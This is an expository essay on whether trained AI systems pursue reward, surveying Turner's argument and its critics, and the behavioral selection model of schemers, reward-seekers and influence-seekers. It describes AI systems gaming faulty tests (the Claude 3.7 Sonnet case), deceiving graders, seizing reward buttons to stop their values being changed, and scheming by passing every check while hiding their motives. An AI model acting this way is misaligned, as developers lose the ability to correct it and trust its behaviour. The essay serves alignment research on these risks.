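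This is compatible with Bowling and colleagues' finding that only one reward function, up to a positive scaling factor, fits a given goal. They require a goal to rank unfinished histories as well as complete ones. Under the original reward, a robot that has just moved from A to B has a total of −1, while one that hasn't moved has 0. With the distance potential, the two totals are equal. Either function suits an owner who cares only about complete trips, but an owner with firm views about every partial trip can't use them interchangeably.

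Shaping changes how the system learns. An algorithm such as Q-learning updates its estimates after every move, and under the original reward its first moves forwards and backwards both bring −1. With the distance potential they bring 0 and −2, so its estimates for the two moves differ at once. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that such a system makes the same updates as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with the potentials built into its estimates. In the batch version of REINFORCE, which weights its updates by the total reward of each episode, the extra rewards act as a baseline. The distance potential adds 3 to the total of every completed trip from A and the perverse one subtracts 5, so neither changes the average update over completed trips.

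A better argument for Turner is that an accurate statement of a goal can be a useless training signal. Suppose the owner wants a clean office, and gives +1 when the whole office is clean and 0 otherwise. An untrained robot never cleans the whole office, so its reward is always 0, REINFORCE multiplies every gradient by 0, and the robot learns nothing. If she rewards it for each can, she states her goal less accurately but gets a cleaner office. Engineers regularly make this choice, often without the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, robotics has relied mostly on ordinary shaping. In tests with a humanoid robot, potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally, though they were much less sensitive to the scale of the added terms.

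Turner's own argument goes further, and its last step is weak. He reasoned that because reward shapes the network's cognition, it does not express relative goodness and "is therefore not an optimization target at all". But a number can drive an update and also measure something. A teacher's grade can change how a student works and still measure how good the essay was. Turner extends his lesson to the loss signals used in other kinds of training, but the same objection applies there. When a network learns to predict text, the loss measures how little probability the network gave to the actual next word, even when an algorithm uses that loss to change the weights.

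RLHF is the most awkward case for Turner. The reward model learns from people's comparisons, so its scores are at least an attempt to express how good those people consider one output relative to another. Planning systems are another exception, because Turner's claim covers only the use of reward to compute updates. A program that compares imagined plans by their predicted reward uses reward to measure the plans, whatever its designer intended.

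A reward function may also be a proxy, a simplified stand-in for what the designer values. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example in which the true value of a situation is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ from exceeding 20. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so someone starts with 3 of each and maximizes happiness alone. All the resources go to happiness, which rises to about 4.25, while beauty falls to 0, so the total drops from 6 to about 4.25.

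The reward model in RLHF is plausibly a proxy in this sense, since it predicts which answers people prefer when they compare them, and developers want more than that. This is a middle position between Turner's view and the reward hypothesis, because it treats the reward as representing only part of what the designer values. But Neth's result concerns what happens when something maximizes the proxy, and whether a trained policy would do that is a separate question.

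### The researchers' target, the algorithm's target and the policy's target

Designers choose rewards because they want a result, and this is a natural reply to Turner. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) describes the user as defining the reward function to encourage the agent to exhibit some desired behaviour. Turner could accept this description. A reinforcement schedule is meant to encourage behaviour, and designers choose one schedule over another based on what they want.

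One reader of Turner's essay argued that the agents in reinforcement learning are the researchers, because they have goals and pursue high reward. They want systems that score well, and methods that use little computing power and data and work across many tasks. They would have little interest in a program written by hand to beat one Atari game, however high its score.

This describes benchmark research well, because the field measures success by reward. It fits the owner of an office robot less well. If her robot learned to tip cans out of the bin and collect them again, its reward would go up, but she would rewrite the reward function. This shows that she wants a clean office and that the reward function was her attempt to get one.

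Another reader proposed that people speak separately of the reinforcement learning algorithm's optimization target and the policy's, and avoid speaking of the "RL agent's" target, which could mean either. This reader compared Turner's criticism with an argument about evolution. It is important that humans don't primarily pursue genetic fitness, but biologists aren't mistaken when they describe evolution as optimizing for fitness.

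The proposal clears up a good deal, but Turner's claim that reward is "not an optimization target at all" is too strong. REINFORCE follows an estimate of the gradient of expected reward, so expected reward is literally what the algorithm optimizes. This doesn't settle what the trained policy pursues. Sutton and Barto describe the agent as "always trying to increase" its reward, which is roughly right if "agent" means the training algorithm but is a prediction that needs evidence if it means a policy whose weights no longer change.

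The same reader predicted that reinforcement learning researchers, if asked in these terms, would mostly give sensible answers. Turner reread *Reward is enough* and conceded that he had misunderstood part of it, and the paper then seemed much less wrong to him. He still thought that Sutton and his colleagues didn't understand the key points, and that his critic underestimated how many people miss them.

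Neither the algorithm's target nor the policy's is necessarily the designer's. The office owner wants a clean office, her algorithm raises the expected number of cans collected, and the policy may pursue cans, a tidy-looking floor, or nothing at all. Alignment researchers usually discuss the gap between her goal and the reward function as outer alignment, and the gap between the reward function and the policy's goal as inner alignment.

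The two targets are easiest to separate when training ends before people start using the system. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan criticize the habit of treating learning as a search for a finished solution, which they call the second dogma, and want the field to pay more attention to systems that never stop learning. In such a system, the update rule keeps changing the network while the system is in use, and "agent" naturally covers both the rule and the network. We can still ask what the network would do if the updates stopped, as in the example of the two levers.

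## Why might a trained system not pursue reward?

The update rule does not determine what a trained system will pursue, so Turner needs separate support for his prediction that the system will not primarily pursue reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* offers five arguments. All five are based on how training can be expected to go, mostly using imagined people and robots, and none includes an experiment. Turner withdrew one of them in a December 2025 follow-up post, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*.

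### Credit assignment

In Turner's pizza example, the diner looks forward to seeing her friends, remembers that the shop is nearby, takes out her wallet and lifts a slice to her mouth. When she tastes it, credit assignment, the process that works out what led to a good result, strengthens the thoughts that brought her there. None of those thoughts was about reward, so Turner sees no reason why the episode should make her want reward.

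Turner describes an exception. If the person in the pizza example had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and over many meals she might have become someone who acts for reward. But she would also have been thinking about the shop and the slice, so credit assignment would have strengthened those thoughts too.

He expects the trash robot to be like the first diner. While it puts trash away, its network is processing the trash in front of the camera, and reward strengthens its routines for spotting and grabbing trash. If the robot later learns that a button issues reward, it won't have a motive to press the button, because it has no habit of acting for reward.

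The conclusion depends on which thoughts the system has when the reward arrives. Plain REINFORCE would strengthen a passing thought about the grader along with everything else in the episode. Turner asked why a system early in training would have such thoughts. A robot that works in a blue room could in principle learn to put trash away because this leads to the wall being blue, but nobody worries that it will.

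The blue wall comparison works only while the robot stays in one room. If the robot works in blue, green and white rooms, thinking about blue walls stops helping, but thinking about what will earn reward helps in every room. Turner partly conceded this, writing that if a system trains on many kinds of task, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, all of them might reinforce thinking about reward, while each task-specific skill is reinforced only by its own task. But he argued that such training selects just as strongly for systems that simply do the tasks. His concession matters more for chatbots, which developers train on a very wide range of tasks, than for a robot that only picks up trash.

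### The drug on the other side of the world

Some people expect reward-seeking because of convergence theorems, which give conditions under which a reinforcement learning algorithm will certainly find a policy that gets as much reward as possible. Turner illustrates them with value iteration. This method keeps an estimate V of the return available from each state and repeatedly updates it from the estimates for neighbouring states, taking the best available action:

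V(s) ← max [R + γV(s′)]

Suppose a drug on the other side of the world, ten steps from home, gives a reward of 1,000, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The first round of updates gives the last stop before the drug a value of 1,000, and the second gives the stop before that a value of 900. The tenth round gives home a value of 1,000 × 0.9⁹, or about 387. Staying at home for a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the best policy is to leave for the drug at once.

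Turner argues that a real system need not learn to pursue reward. A robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so sensible designers don't make it explore that thoroughly, and it may never learn what its reward button does. Convergence theorems that assume the robot tries every action then don't apply to it.

He is right about the theorems, though value iteration is an odd example because it doesn't explore. It starts with a complete model of the world, including every reward. Only algorithms that learn from experience need to try everything. The standard guarantee for Q-learning assumes that the system keeps trying every action in every state and stores a separate estimate for each combination. A neural network that controls a robot or writes text meets neither condition.

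However, the lack of a guarantee that a system will seek reward is not evidence that it won't. Systems can generalize to things they have never tried, just as people travel to try a drug they have only read about. Exploration is also less dangerous in software than for a robot. A coding model that wrecks its test environment loses only one episode, and developers can run many more. Readers of Turner's 2025 post disagreed about whether a model trained this way would ever manage to overwrite its reward. One thought this would be very difficult in a professional setup, even one that nobody had deliberately secured, while another thought it quite plausible that a model would succeed.

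Turner acknowledged that if the robot bumps the button by accident early in training, credit assignment makes it more likely to press the button again. He recommended keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it. This advice is sensible, but it relies on a careful designer rather than on how training works.

### The red goal

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for getting reward. In his example, a system gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Training then selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. Turner is replying to the many people who take selection for getting reward as a reason to expect systems that want it.

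Three hypothetical policies move through a maze where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The goal-seeker heads for the goal, the red-seeker heads for anything red, and the reward-seeker works out what will earn the most reward and does that. The last two rows of the table show situations that did not occur in training.

| Situation | Goal-seeker | Red-seeker | Reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
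| Training maze, with a red goal | Goal, reward 1 | Goal, reward 1 | Goal, reward 1 |
| Blue goal, with a red ball elsewhere | Goal, reward 1 | Ball, reward 0 | Goal, reward 1 |
| Red goal, with a button that gives a reward of 5 | Goal, reward 1 | Goal, reward 1 | Button, reward 5 |

In a thousand training episodes, each policy earns a total reward of 1,000. If the engineers use a baseline, the updates also stop, because every reward equals the average of 1 and the multiplier is 0. Training leaves all three policies as they are. Repainting the goal distinguishes the red-seeker from the other two, but the reward-seeker behaves exactly like the goal-seeker until someone offers it the button.

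Researchers have trained a policy much like the red-seeker. They taught a network to steer a simulated mouse to a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still ran to the upper right corner.

The red goal shows that selection for reward doesn't by itself favor either the reward-seeker or the goal-seeker, so something else must determine which one training produces. Turner thought it would be the order of learning, because a system would come to care about something that accompanied reward, such as clean floors, well before it came to care about reward. Complexity may matter as well. The reward-seeker has to know that there is a reward, predict what will earn it, and still find the goal. A small maze network would have to learn much more to do this, but perhaps a large language model would not, since it can already do most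 of it.

The tie also requires reward and the goal to match perfectly. If the button had appeared in one of every hundred training episodes, and the reward-seeker had pressed it, its average reward would have been 1.04, against 1.00 for the others. Real graders make mistakes, and the argument that training favours reward-seeking starts from that fact.

### Refusing to press the button

Suppose training has produced a robot that wants trash in the can and understands how its training works. The robot can foresee that pressing its reward button would lead to an update that makes it more likely to press the button again. After enough of these updates, it would press the button all day and leave the trash on the floor. The robot doesn't want that now, so it doesn't press the button.

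Turner thinks systems with almost any goal would reason this way, because a system that keeps its goal is more likely to achieve it. He gives the same explanation for why people don't usually wirehead (stimulate their brain's reward system directly). Someone who cares about dogs doesn't want to become someone who cares only about the stimulation.

The argument assumes that the robot already has a goal other than reward. It can explain why that goal would last, but not why training would produce it, and a robot that wanted reward would protect its own goal in the same way. The argument also assumes that the robot has foresight, which a simple policy lacks, and that its weights are still being updated. Once the weights are fixed, pressing the button no longer changes the robot, so avoiding change is no reason to refuse. A robot that wants only clean floors would have no particular reason to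 press it either.

A system can also protect its goals by earning a high reward. Some of Turner's readers discussed a system that likes raspberries but gets reward for picking blueberries. It might avoid blueberries, because picking them would strengthen the habit. Or it might pick them so that training doesn't change it, and go back to raspberries later. In the second case it would be a schemer, a system that behaves well in training in order to pursue a goal afterwards. One reader suggested that which strategy would protect the system's goal depends on whether training strengthens particular decisions or keeps or discards whole policies.

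Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the 2022 essay, pointed out that the robot might well seize the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values. He called this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. The distinction may matter little to the robot's owner, who loses control of the button either way.

### What a language model knows before its first reward

Turner made an argument about timing that he later withdrew. He reasoned that reward-seeking would probably have to appear early in training, before other goals took hold, to become a system's main goal. But he thought the system wouldn't know about reward that early, so it couldn't seek it. This seemed to fit people, who value their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

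The argument doesn't fit language models, because they have already learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. In the 2025 post, Turner wrote that he hadn't realized this in 2022, when he did not yet deeply understand language models and was more comfortable thinking about robots. In the original essay, he had noted that he hadn't analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model.

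Without this argument, the credit assignment argument is also weaker, because a language model, unlike the trash robot, may well think about reward while it works. Turner accepts that training could reinforce such thoughts, which is one reason he considers direct reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022.

He gives two other reasons a model might pursue reward. Models may have absorbed the stereotype that smart AIs always try to get reward, and a model that regards itself as a smart AI might then behave accordingly. He also now thinks it is much easier to get language models to do what developers intend, so developers who wanted a reward optimizer could probably make one by telling or training a model to prioritize reward.

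Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning will not "spontaneously" produce a reward optimizer, and he set out what would prove him wrong. A credible published result would have to show a trained system that, across varied tasks and given a clear choice, chooses more than 70% of the time to get reward without doing the task rather than do the task without getting reward. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that encourage it. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns the reward. Finding an unintended solution to the task would not count. He also predicts that nobody will show this happening independently of what models have read about badly behaved AI.

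These conditions make the prediction testable, but they are narrower than his 2022 definition, which depended only on what the system chooses. They also leave some cases unclear. A program that passes its tests but doesn't work is an unintended solution, and it arguably also deceives the process that assigns the reward.

### The comparison with evolution

Turner's shortest reply to the selection argument is that the same reasoning would imply that people pursue inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success in passing on genes through one's own offspring and those of relatives. Evolution selected our ancestors for this, but people don't make it their aim. Selecting for something therefore doesn't guarantee a creature that pursues it.

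Writers who expect advanced AI to be catastrophic also compare training to evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the comparison to argue that even very exact training on an objective doesn't put that objective into the system, which would make it hard to give an AI the goals its developers want. According to Turner, Yudkowsky assumed elsewhere in the same list of arguments that reinforcement learning produces systems that optimize reward. The comparison with evolution counts against that assumption.

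For evolution to serve as a counterexample, it is enough that people don't make genetic fitness their overriding aim. Nate Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, hoped this was uncontroversial, since people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value. Contraception is the usual example. Soares distinguished this point from his more disputed claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI cared about goodness only the way people care about fitness.

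Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) disputes the premise that evolution optimized humans for fitness. Evolution selects for particular traits, which change with conditions. It favours thick fur in a cold place and thin fur after a move to a warm one. In some conditions it favours bacteria that produce a toxin and its antidote, and in others bacteria that produce neither. Fitness measures how strongly selection acts on these traits. By contrast, DeepMind's AlphaGo received reward for winning at Go throughout its training. On Sotala's view, the fact that people don't aim at fitness is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about a system trained on one fixed objective.

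A reader commenting on Sotala's post argued that selecting for thick fur in the cold and thin fur in the heat is the same as selecting for a single rule that covers both. In principle, fitness is one enormous rule of this kind, but animals don't pursue it explicitly because doing so would take too many resources. A dragonfly's brain, for example, is too small to understand fitness, and the benefits of a bigger one wouldn't justify the resources it would need. The reader expected reinforcement learning likewise to produce the simplest policy that matches the designer's values on the training data. Complexity would then decide between policies that do equally well in training, such as the three maze policies.

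Sotala accepted a modest version of the comparison, that a trained system's behaviour may depart by some unknown amount from what its training favoured. He rejected the stronger version, that the human record shows catastrophic departure is the default, because most people still want children and we still recognize the motives of Homer's characters. Another participant answered that old motives can produce new behaviour. People have always feared disease, but they could not try to eradicate smallpox until recently. Similarly, a robot that pursues something correlated with reward could surprise its owner once it gains new abilities, even if its motives stay the same.

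The most important difference here between evolution and reinforcement learning is what the learner knows. Our distant ancestors could not have set out to spread their genes because they did not know genes existed, whereas a language model knows about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Evolution is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that selection must produce a system that pursues what it was selected for, but it is weak evidence about how likely a language model is to pursue reward.

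### The comparison with brains

Evolution also works indirectly, by shaping genes that build a brain, which then does the learning. Some participants in these debates think a training run is more like learning within one lifetime than like evolution, which they compare to the researchers who design the reward function.

Dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells release to signal to others, appears to play a large part in this learning. In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine cells in monkeys that were given drops of juice. An unexpected drop caused a burst of activity. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells responded to the light and no longer to the juice. If no juice followed the light, their activity fell below normal when the juice was due.

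The pattern matches the prediction error, a quantity in reinforcement learning that measures how much better things went than expected:

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a drop of juice gives a reward of 1 and no further reward follows. Before learning, the monkey expects nothing, so the error when the juice arrives is 1. Once it has learned to expect juice after the light, the error is 1 − 1 = 0 if the juice arrives and 0 − 1 = −1 if it doesn't.

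If dopamine trains the brain in this way, juice that the monkey fully expects produces no training signal, so the signal doesn't measure how good the juice is. Someone who pursued the signal would look for pleasant surprises, even if that meant giving up reliable pleasures. Turner's pizza story blurs the distinction between pleasure and the training signal by having the taste release "reward". He said in a footnote that he didn't know how pleasure relates to prediction error but doubted that they were the same.

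Experiments support his doubt. Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish wanting something, which depends heavily on dopamine, from liking it. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop looking for food and will starve without help, but they still make the usual facial expressions of enjoyment when researchers put sugar water in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for sweet food without showing more enjoyment of it. The signal that drives learning, the urge to act and the pleasure can therefore vary separately, and a claim that people pursue reward could be about any of them.

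Seth Herd, who has researched dopamine, argued in the 2024 online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* that people do optimize for reward, but badly. He identified fun with frequent, strong dopamine spikes, and expected more rational people to pursue future reward more accurately. Most people say they would refuse the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them a lifetime of wonderful simulated experiences. Herd argued that they refuse because they vividly imagine the suffering of the family they would leave behind, and this outweighs the pleasures when they roughly add everything up.

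A reader replied that any such effect must be small, because some very rational people choose what they value over reward. Herd's account is also hard to test, since he can explain any refusal as poor optimization, and he said he wasn't sure how anyone would test it empirically. His definition of fun fits poorly with the mouse results, in which extra dopamine made the mice want more without apparently enjoying more.

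Turner's view of people is closer to Herd's than the title of his essay suggests. He thought that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure counts as reward, that is the choice a reward optimizer would make. Turner concluded that people and intelligent trained systems will care about reward to some degree, but that it won't be their main motive.

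In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner published the experiment that comes nearest to a reward button in biology. They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to give themselves a small current. Rats with electrodes in certain areas pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour. In the 1960s, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press either a lever for food or a lever for brain stimulation, and some of the rats chose the stimulation and starved.

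These rats had spent their lives seeking food, and that did not protect them. But they did not want the current until they had felt it. They discovered it by pressing the lever, the accidental route that Turner allowed for, and presumably couldn't foresee what continued pressing would do to them. We can therefore learn from the experiments what may happen to a simple learner that finds the button, but much less about one that understands the button in advance.

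People can foresee the effects of addictive drugs, and most avoid them. This fits Turner's view that people have other values to protect. One reader of the 2025 post suggested instead that people avoid drugs because they are a bad strategy for getting reward over a lifetime, and thought many people would try wireheading if it worked reliably. Another reader pointed to obesity as a milder case, because people overeat now that food is far more rewarding than it used to be. The second reader added that drugs cripple people, while pursuing its reward function would probably make an AI more capable.

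Avoiding drugs is consistent with both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Addiction fits neither very well. Some people keep taking a drug they no longer enjoy and sincerely want to quit. Their behaviour looks more like the result of strong reinforcement than the pursuit of a goal. Similarly, a trained policy might repeatedly press a reward button out of habit, without representing reward as something it wants.

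### Readers who thought the essay went too far

Several critics agreed that the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't make trained systems want reward, but thought Turner had concluded too much from this. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had made a similar point earlier, commented that Turner had stated it far too strongly and that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner believed, even among reinforcement learning researchers. Turner had called any reasoning that starts from reward optimization suspect until it has independent support. Ngo objected that this presumes other writers meant the premise in the mistaken sense, and he suggested first looking for readings of their work that are consistent with Turner's point.

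Ngo also disagreed with Turner's advice to stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximize and concentrate on building good cognition. He thought that improving reward functions step by step was a very good way to get the cognition developers want, and that they had very few other ways. Turner answered that he had little idea how to improve a reward function to do this, because nobody knows which rewards produce which kinds of thinking. This describes the difficulty fairly, but it doesn't make reward functions less important, since developers still have to choose one even if they can't predict exactly what it will do to a network.

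Researchers who published a 2019 paper about trained systems with goals of their own told Turner that it already contained his basic point. He replied that the paper still called reward an objective. One of them asked why that mattered if both sides agreed that reward affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations in the network. Turner thought the word "objective" failed to convey how this works. On this point they seem to have disagreed about how well the label communicates, rather than about what training does.

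*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a 2023 response, calls Turner's claims true and important but weakens his prediction to say that trained policies do not necessarily maximize reward. Another commenter on the original essay proposed the same change. Turner's arguments support this weaker prediction much better than his own, because most of them remove a reason to expect reward-seeking without showing that something else is more likely.

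Some of the remaining disagreement comes from people meaning different things by "get reward". A reader of the 2025 post said he often describes reinforcement learning as making an AI want to get reward, by which he means that the AI tries to do whatever the reward function would score highly if nobody tampered with it. Such a system might not press the button in the maze, so it may not be a reward optimizer by Turner's definition. The reader doubted that the difference matters much in practice. Someone else replied that it matters a lot for planning, because developers who expect an AI to pursue the literal reward signal have more reason to protect the reward function from interference.

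Olli Järviniemi wrote in a review that Turner's essay had finally made the problem of inner alignment clear to him, and that replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater" had helped. He retracted the review for a time, then reinstated it. He called the retraction an overreaction and attributed it to not knowing the details of the algorithms people use and to conforming to people who disagreed with Turner. When he reinstated the review, he added an example of reward-seeking that he thought had already happened. Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cheated on unit tests, the automatic checks that a program has to pass. Turner classifies this as specification gaming, which Turner's prediction doesn't cover. Järviniemi was still unsure how strategic such behaviour would become.

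## When would training favour a system that reasons about its reward?

In Turner's red-goal example, training can't distinguish a system that wants reward from one that wants to do the task, because both always get the same reward. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, doubts that real training works like that. In a comment on *Reward is not the optimization target*, he agreed that trained policies are probably not purely optimizing anything. But he expected that, once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Gradient descent would then usually select for the reward-seeking policy over time. Limited exploration would leave a system pursuing the task instead of reward only if doing the task and getting reward matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely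 strong condition.

Suppose a coding model trains on tasks with automatic tests, and in one task out of 20 the test accepts only an incorrect program. A model that always writes the correct program gets an average reward of 0.95. A model that works out what each test will accept, and writes that, gets 1.00. The difference comes entirely from the faulty tests, and it exists only if the second model predicts the tests well and does just as well on the other 19 tasks.

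Christiano defended a similar view against Richard Ngo, in a discussion of researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument that standard training methods would probably lead to an AI takeover. Ngo expected reward to be a hard goal to learn, because it is an abstract concept that a policy doesn't observe while it acts. He compared this with people, who care about their children much more readily than about their genes. Christiano replied that reward plays as central a role in training as the data the system observes. He rejected the comparison with genes because models will understand the idea of reward during training. He thought a better comparison was between wanting children and wanting to leave a legacy after death, since people want both even though nobody observes their own legacy.

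Christiano also described a causal chain in which a system does the task, people believe that it did, it gets high reward, and the training algorithm selects it. Whenever people misjudge the work, a system that cares about their judgement gets more reward than one that cares only about the work. Over many such cases, training should favour systems that care about the later links in the chain.

He claimed that this was plausible. He found Ngo's objections more persuasive against the view that an AI will definitely seize power to get reward than against the view that there is a 50% chance it will. Cotra likewise gave about a 50% chance that a system would care about some version of reward. Turner gave a 2–5% chance that a system would make decisions primarily on the basis of something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that it would care about reward at least somewhat for its own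 sake. Cotra's estimate is not far from Turner's second figure, so much of their disagreement is about how strong the motive would be.

In an appendix on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra challenged doubters to show that a pretrained model has some capability, such as recognizing red, and then describe training that rewards its use, such as rewarding the model for approaching red objects. They would then have to predict correctly that the model will do some other particular thing instead, such as approach purple objects. She expected most people to think this would be very hard. The mouse that ran to the corner instead of the cheese is a partial answer, but in its training the corner predicted reward as well as the cheese did. Cotra's challenge is a good reply to someone who thinks a model will ignore a useful ability. It has less force where thinking about reward adds little to the reward the model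 gets by simply doing the task.

Christiano similarly conceded that a system optimizing reward might not do much better than various "soups of heuristics", meaning collections of narrow habits that together earn a high reward. If so, we have no strong reason to predict which of these training will produce.

### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, developed a framework for comparing these possibilities in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). They treat a system's decisions as the combined result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that affect its actions. The trash robot might have one that makes it reach out when its camera shows trash nearby.

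A pattern has influence to the extent that the system would act differently without it. If disabling the reaching pattern cut the probability of grabbing nearby trash from 90% to 20%, the pattern would have a lot of influence in that situation. Training selects a pattern when it increases the pattern's influence, and reinforcement learning does this based on the behaviour the pattern causes.

Some patterns are motivations. A motivation to get X favours actions the system believes will lead to X. Even a tendency to close every bracket in a program counts as a motivation. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word to describe how a system's inputs relate to its actions, without claiming that the network contains separate parts for beliefs and desires.

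To predict which patterns gain influence, they draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Their example is a coding system whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. In simplified form, the graph is:

code → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term effects

Deployment is when people use the system for real work. The arrow from reward to influence stands for the training update, which strengthens the patterns behind well-rewarded actions. To work out how strongly training selects a pattern, we identify the actions it would lead to, then follow the arrows to see how much those actions increase the pattern's influence.

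A system motivated to pass only correct tests earns fairly high reward, but it loses some when a test is wrong. Whether training favours a system motivated to get a high number in the log files, where the computer records rewards, depends on whether the system can edit those files. If it can't, its best option is to pass the tests, and training strengthens the motive. If it can edit them without changing the reward used for training, it gets its high number, but training doesn't strengthen the motive.

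This framework incorporates Turner's point that training selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward, and it shows why many different motives might survive training.

### Three kinds of motivation that fit training

In the simplified graph, three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum reward.

A fitness-seeker is a system whose goal is to be selected by training, or to obtain a close cause of selection. Reward-seekers are the best-known example. An influence-seeker is a fitness-seeker that aims to keep its influence over behaviour and would give up reward to do so.

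Schemers try to be selected because that will later let them get something else they want. In the usual example, a system wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It therefore wants power, and it has to be deployed to get power, so it earns a high reward now.

An optimal kludge is a mixture of narrow drives that together happen to produce the best-rewarded behaviour. One drive might be towards passing faulty tests and another towards scoring well with the reward model, and there may be no drive towards reward itself.

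These motives can produce the same behaviour in training, so developers need unusual situations to distinguish them. One is an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer the system a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. The system understands that if it accepts, the developers will probably remove the tendency before deployment.

| Motivation | When a training test is faulty | In an honest test |
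|---|---|---|
| Doing what the developers intend | Writes the correct program and loses reward | Declines |
| Getting reward | Passes the test | Accepts |
| Keeping its influence | Passes the test | Declines, so that developers don't remove it |
| A later goal, pursued by scheming | Passes the test | Probably declines, for the same reason |
| A mixture of narrow drives | Passes the test if one of the drives covers this case | Depends on the drives |

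Turner's definition of a reward optimizer depends on a choice much like the one in the last column. An influence-seeker would often not count as a reward optimizer, because it turns down reward to stay in use. Turner's prediction could therefore be right even if training produced a system that thinks constantly about how its developers will judge it.

The intended motivation does worst in the faulty-test column. Developers can reduce its disadvantage by fixing the tests or changing what they ask for. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, so a model that follows instructions no longer loses reward. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that training rarely reaches the best possible behaviour. Many current models probably finish training without learning certain kinds of specification gaming because they never tried them.

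### What decides among them

If several motives earn the same reward, other influences must determine which one appears. Mallen and Shlegeris call these influences implicit priors. They loosely compare the process to updating a probability, in which a motive's final chance of appearing depends on its starting chance and how well its behaviour scores.

Simplicity may favour reward-seeking and scheming, because a single general motive can guide behaviour in every situation, perhaps using fewer of the network's parameters than a long list of drives. Speed favours narrow habits, which take less computation than reasoning about reward. It favours reward-seeking over scheming, because a schemer must also reason about how reward serves a later goal. Counting arguments favour schemers over fitness-seekers, because a huge number of long-term goals would give a system a reason to scheme. One reader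 objected that such a count is uninformative unless we know which goals neural networks tend to learn. This seems right, since there are also many ways for a network to have no long-term goal.

Pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text, still affects current models a good deal after reinforcement learning. Mallen and Shlegeris expect its effect to weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning. The motivation that developers intend might start with an advantage if their written rules and the text the model has read make that motivation familiar to the model.

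They also give a reason to expect training to favour general motives over mixtures of narrow drives. A system facing a new kind of task has no narrow drive suited to it. If the system knows what would earn reward there, acting on that knowledge produces the best-rewarded behaviour, and training strengthens the motive to do so. This happens again with every new kind of task. But the argument depends on there being many kinds. Developers might use only a few types of reward function, in which case one drive for each would be enough.

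Developers also exert selection when they test a model before release with evaluations they didn't use in training, and change the training if they don't like the results. This puts a reward-seeker at a disadvantage, because a successful honest test would expose it, but a schemer or influence-seeker has a reason to pass every check. Better checks can select for the intended motivation, though weak ones may select for systems that are good at hiding their motives.

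Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that the framework would help little if motives depend heavily on the order of events in training. Suppose a model tries an obvious form of cheating early on, loses reward for it several times, and never tries anything similar again. A subtler version might have earned more reward than honest work, but the model never discovers it. The diagram describes a single typical episode, so it can't represent this history. The diagram also assumes that a system understands its situation well. A schemer that can't distinguish a test from real use may reveal itself in the test, and developers could then train the tendency away.

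The post's largest omission is reflection, in which a system thinks about its own goals and changes them. The curator who chose the post for its forum's front page pointed out the omission and expected reflection to be one of the main influences on powerful AI. Mallen later agreed that reflection and deliberation might even be the dominant influence. A system that reconsiders its goals during deployment could move away from whatever its training favoured, much as human culture has led people to want things that played no part in their evolution.

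### Wanting to be selected rather than wanting reward

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) argues that if reward-seekers are plausible, other fitness-seekers are too. Reward-seeking is usually considered plausible because it is a simple goal that works across all tasks and requires no reasoning about distant consequences, but several other goals have the same advantages.

Training could favour a system that tries to maximize the return on each individual action, since basic policy-gradient training reinforces an action according to the return that follows it. When a language model gets a single reward for a whole answer and there is no discounting, every action in the answer has the same return, so a system that cares about the return on its current action behaves exactly like one that cares about the reward for the whole episode. If rewards arrive at several points, the two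 can differ, because a system that cares only about the current action has no interest in rewards it has already received and may not care whether earlier or later actions score well.

The details of an algorithm can also keep a higher reward from producing stronger selection. PPO limits how far one update can move an action's probability, and once an action reaches that limit, a higher reward has no further effect. A pattern of reasoning that favoured gambles on an enormous reward could therefore gain less influence than one that favoured reliable increases in its own probability.

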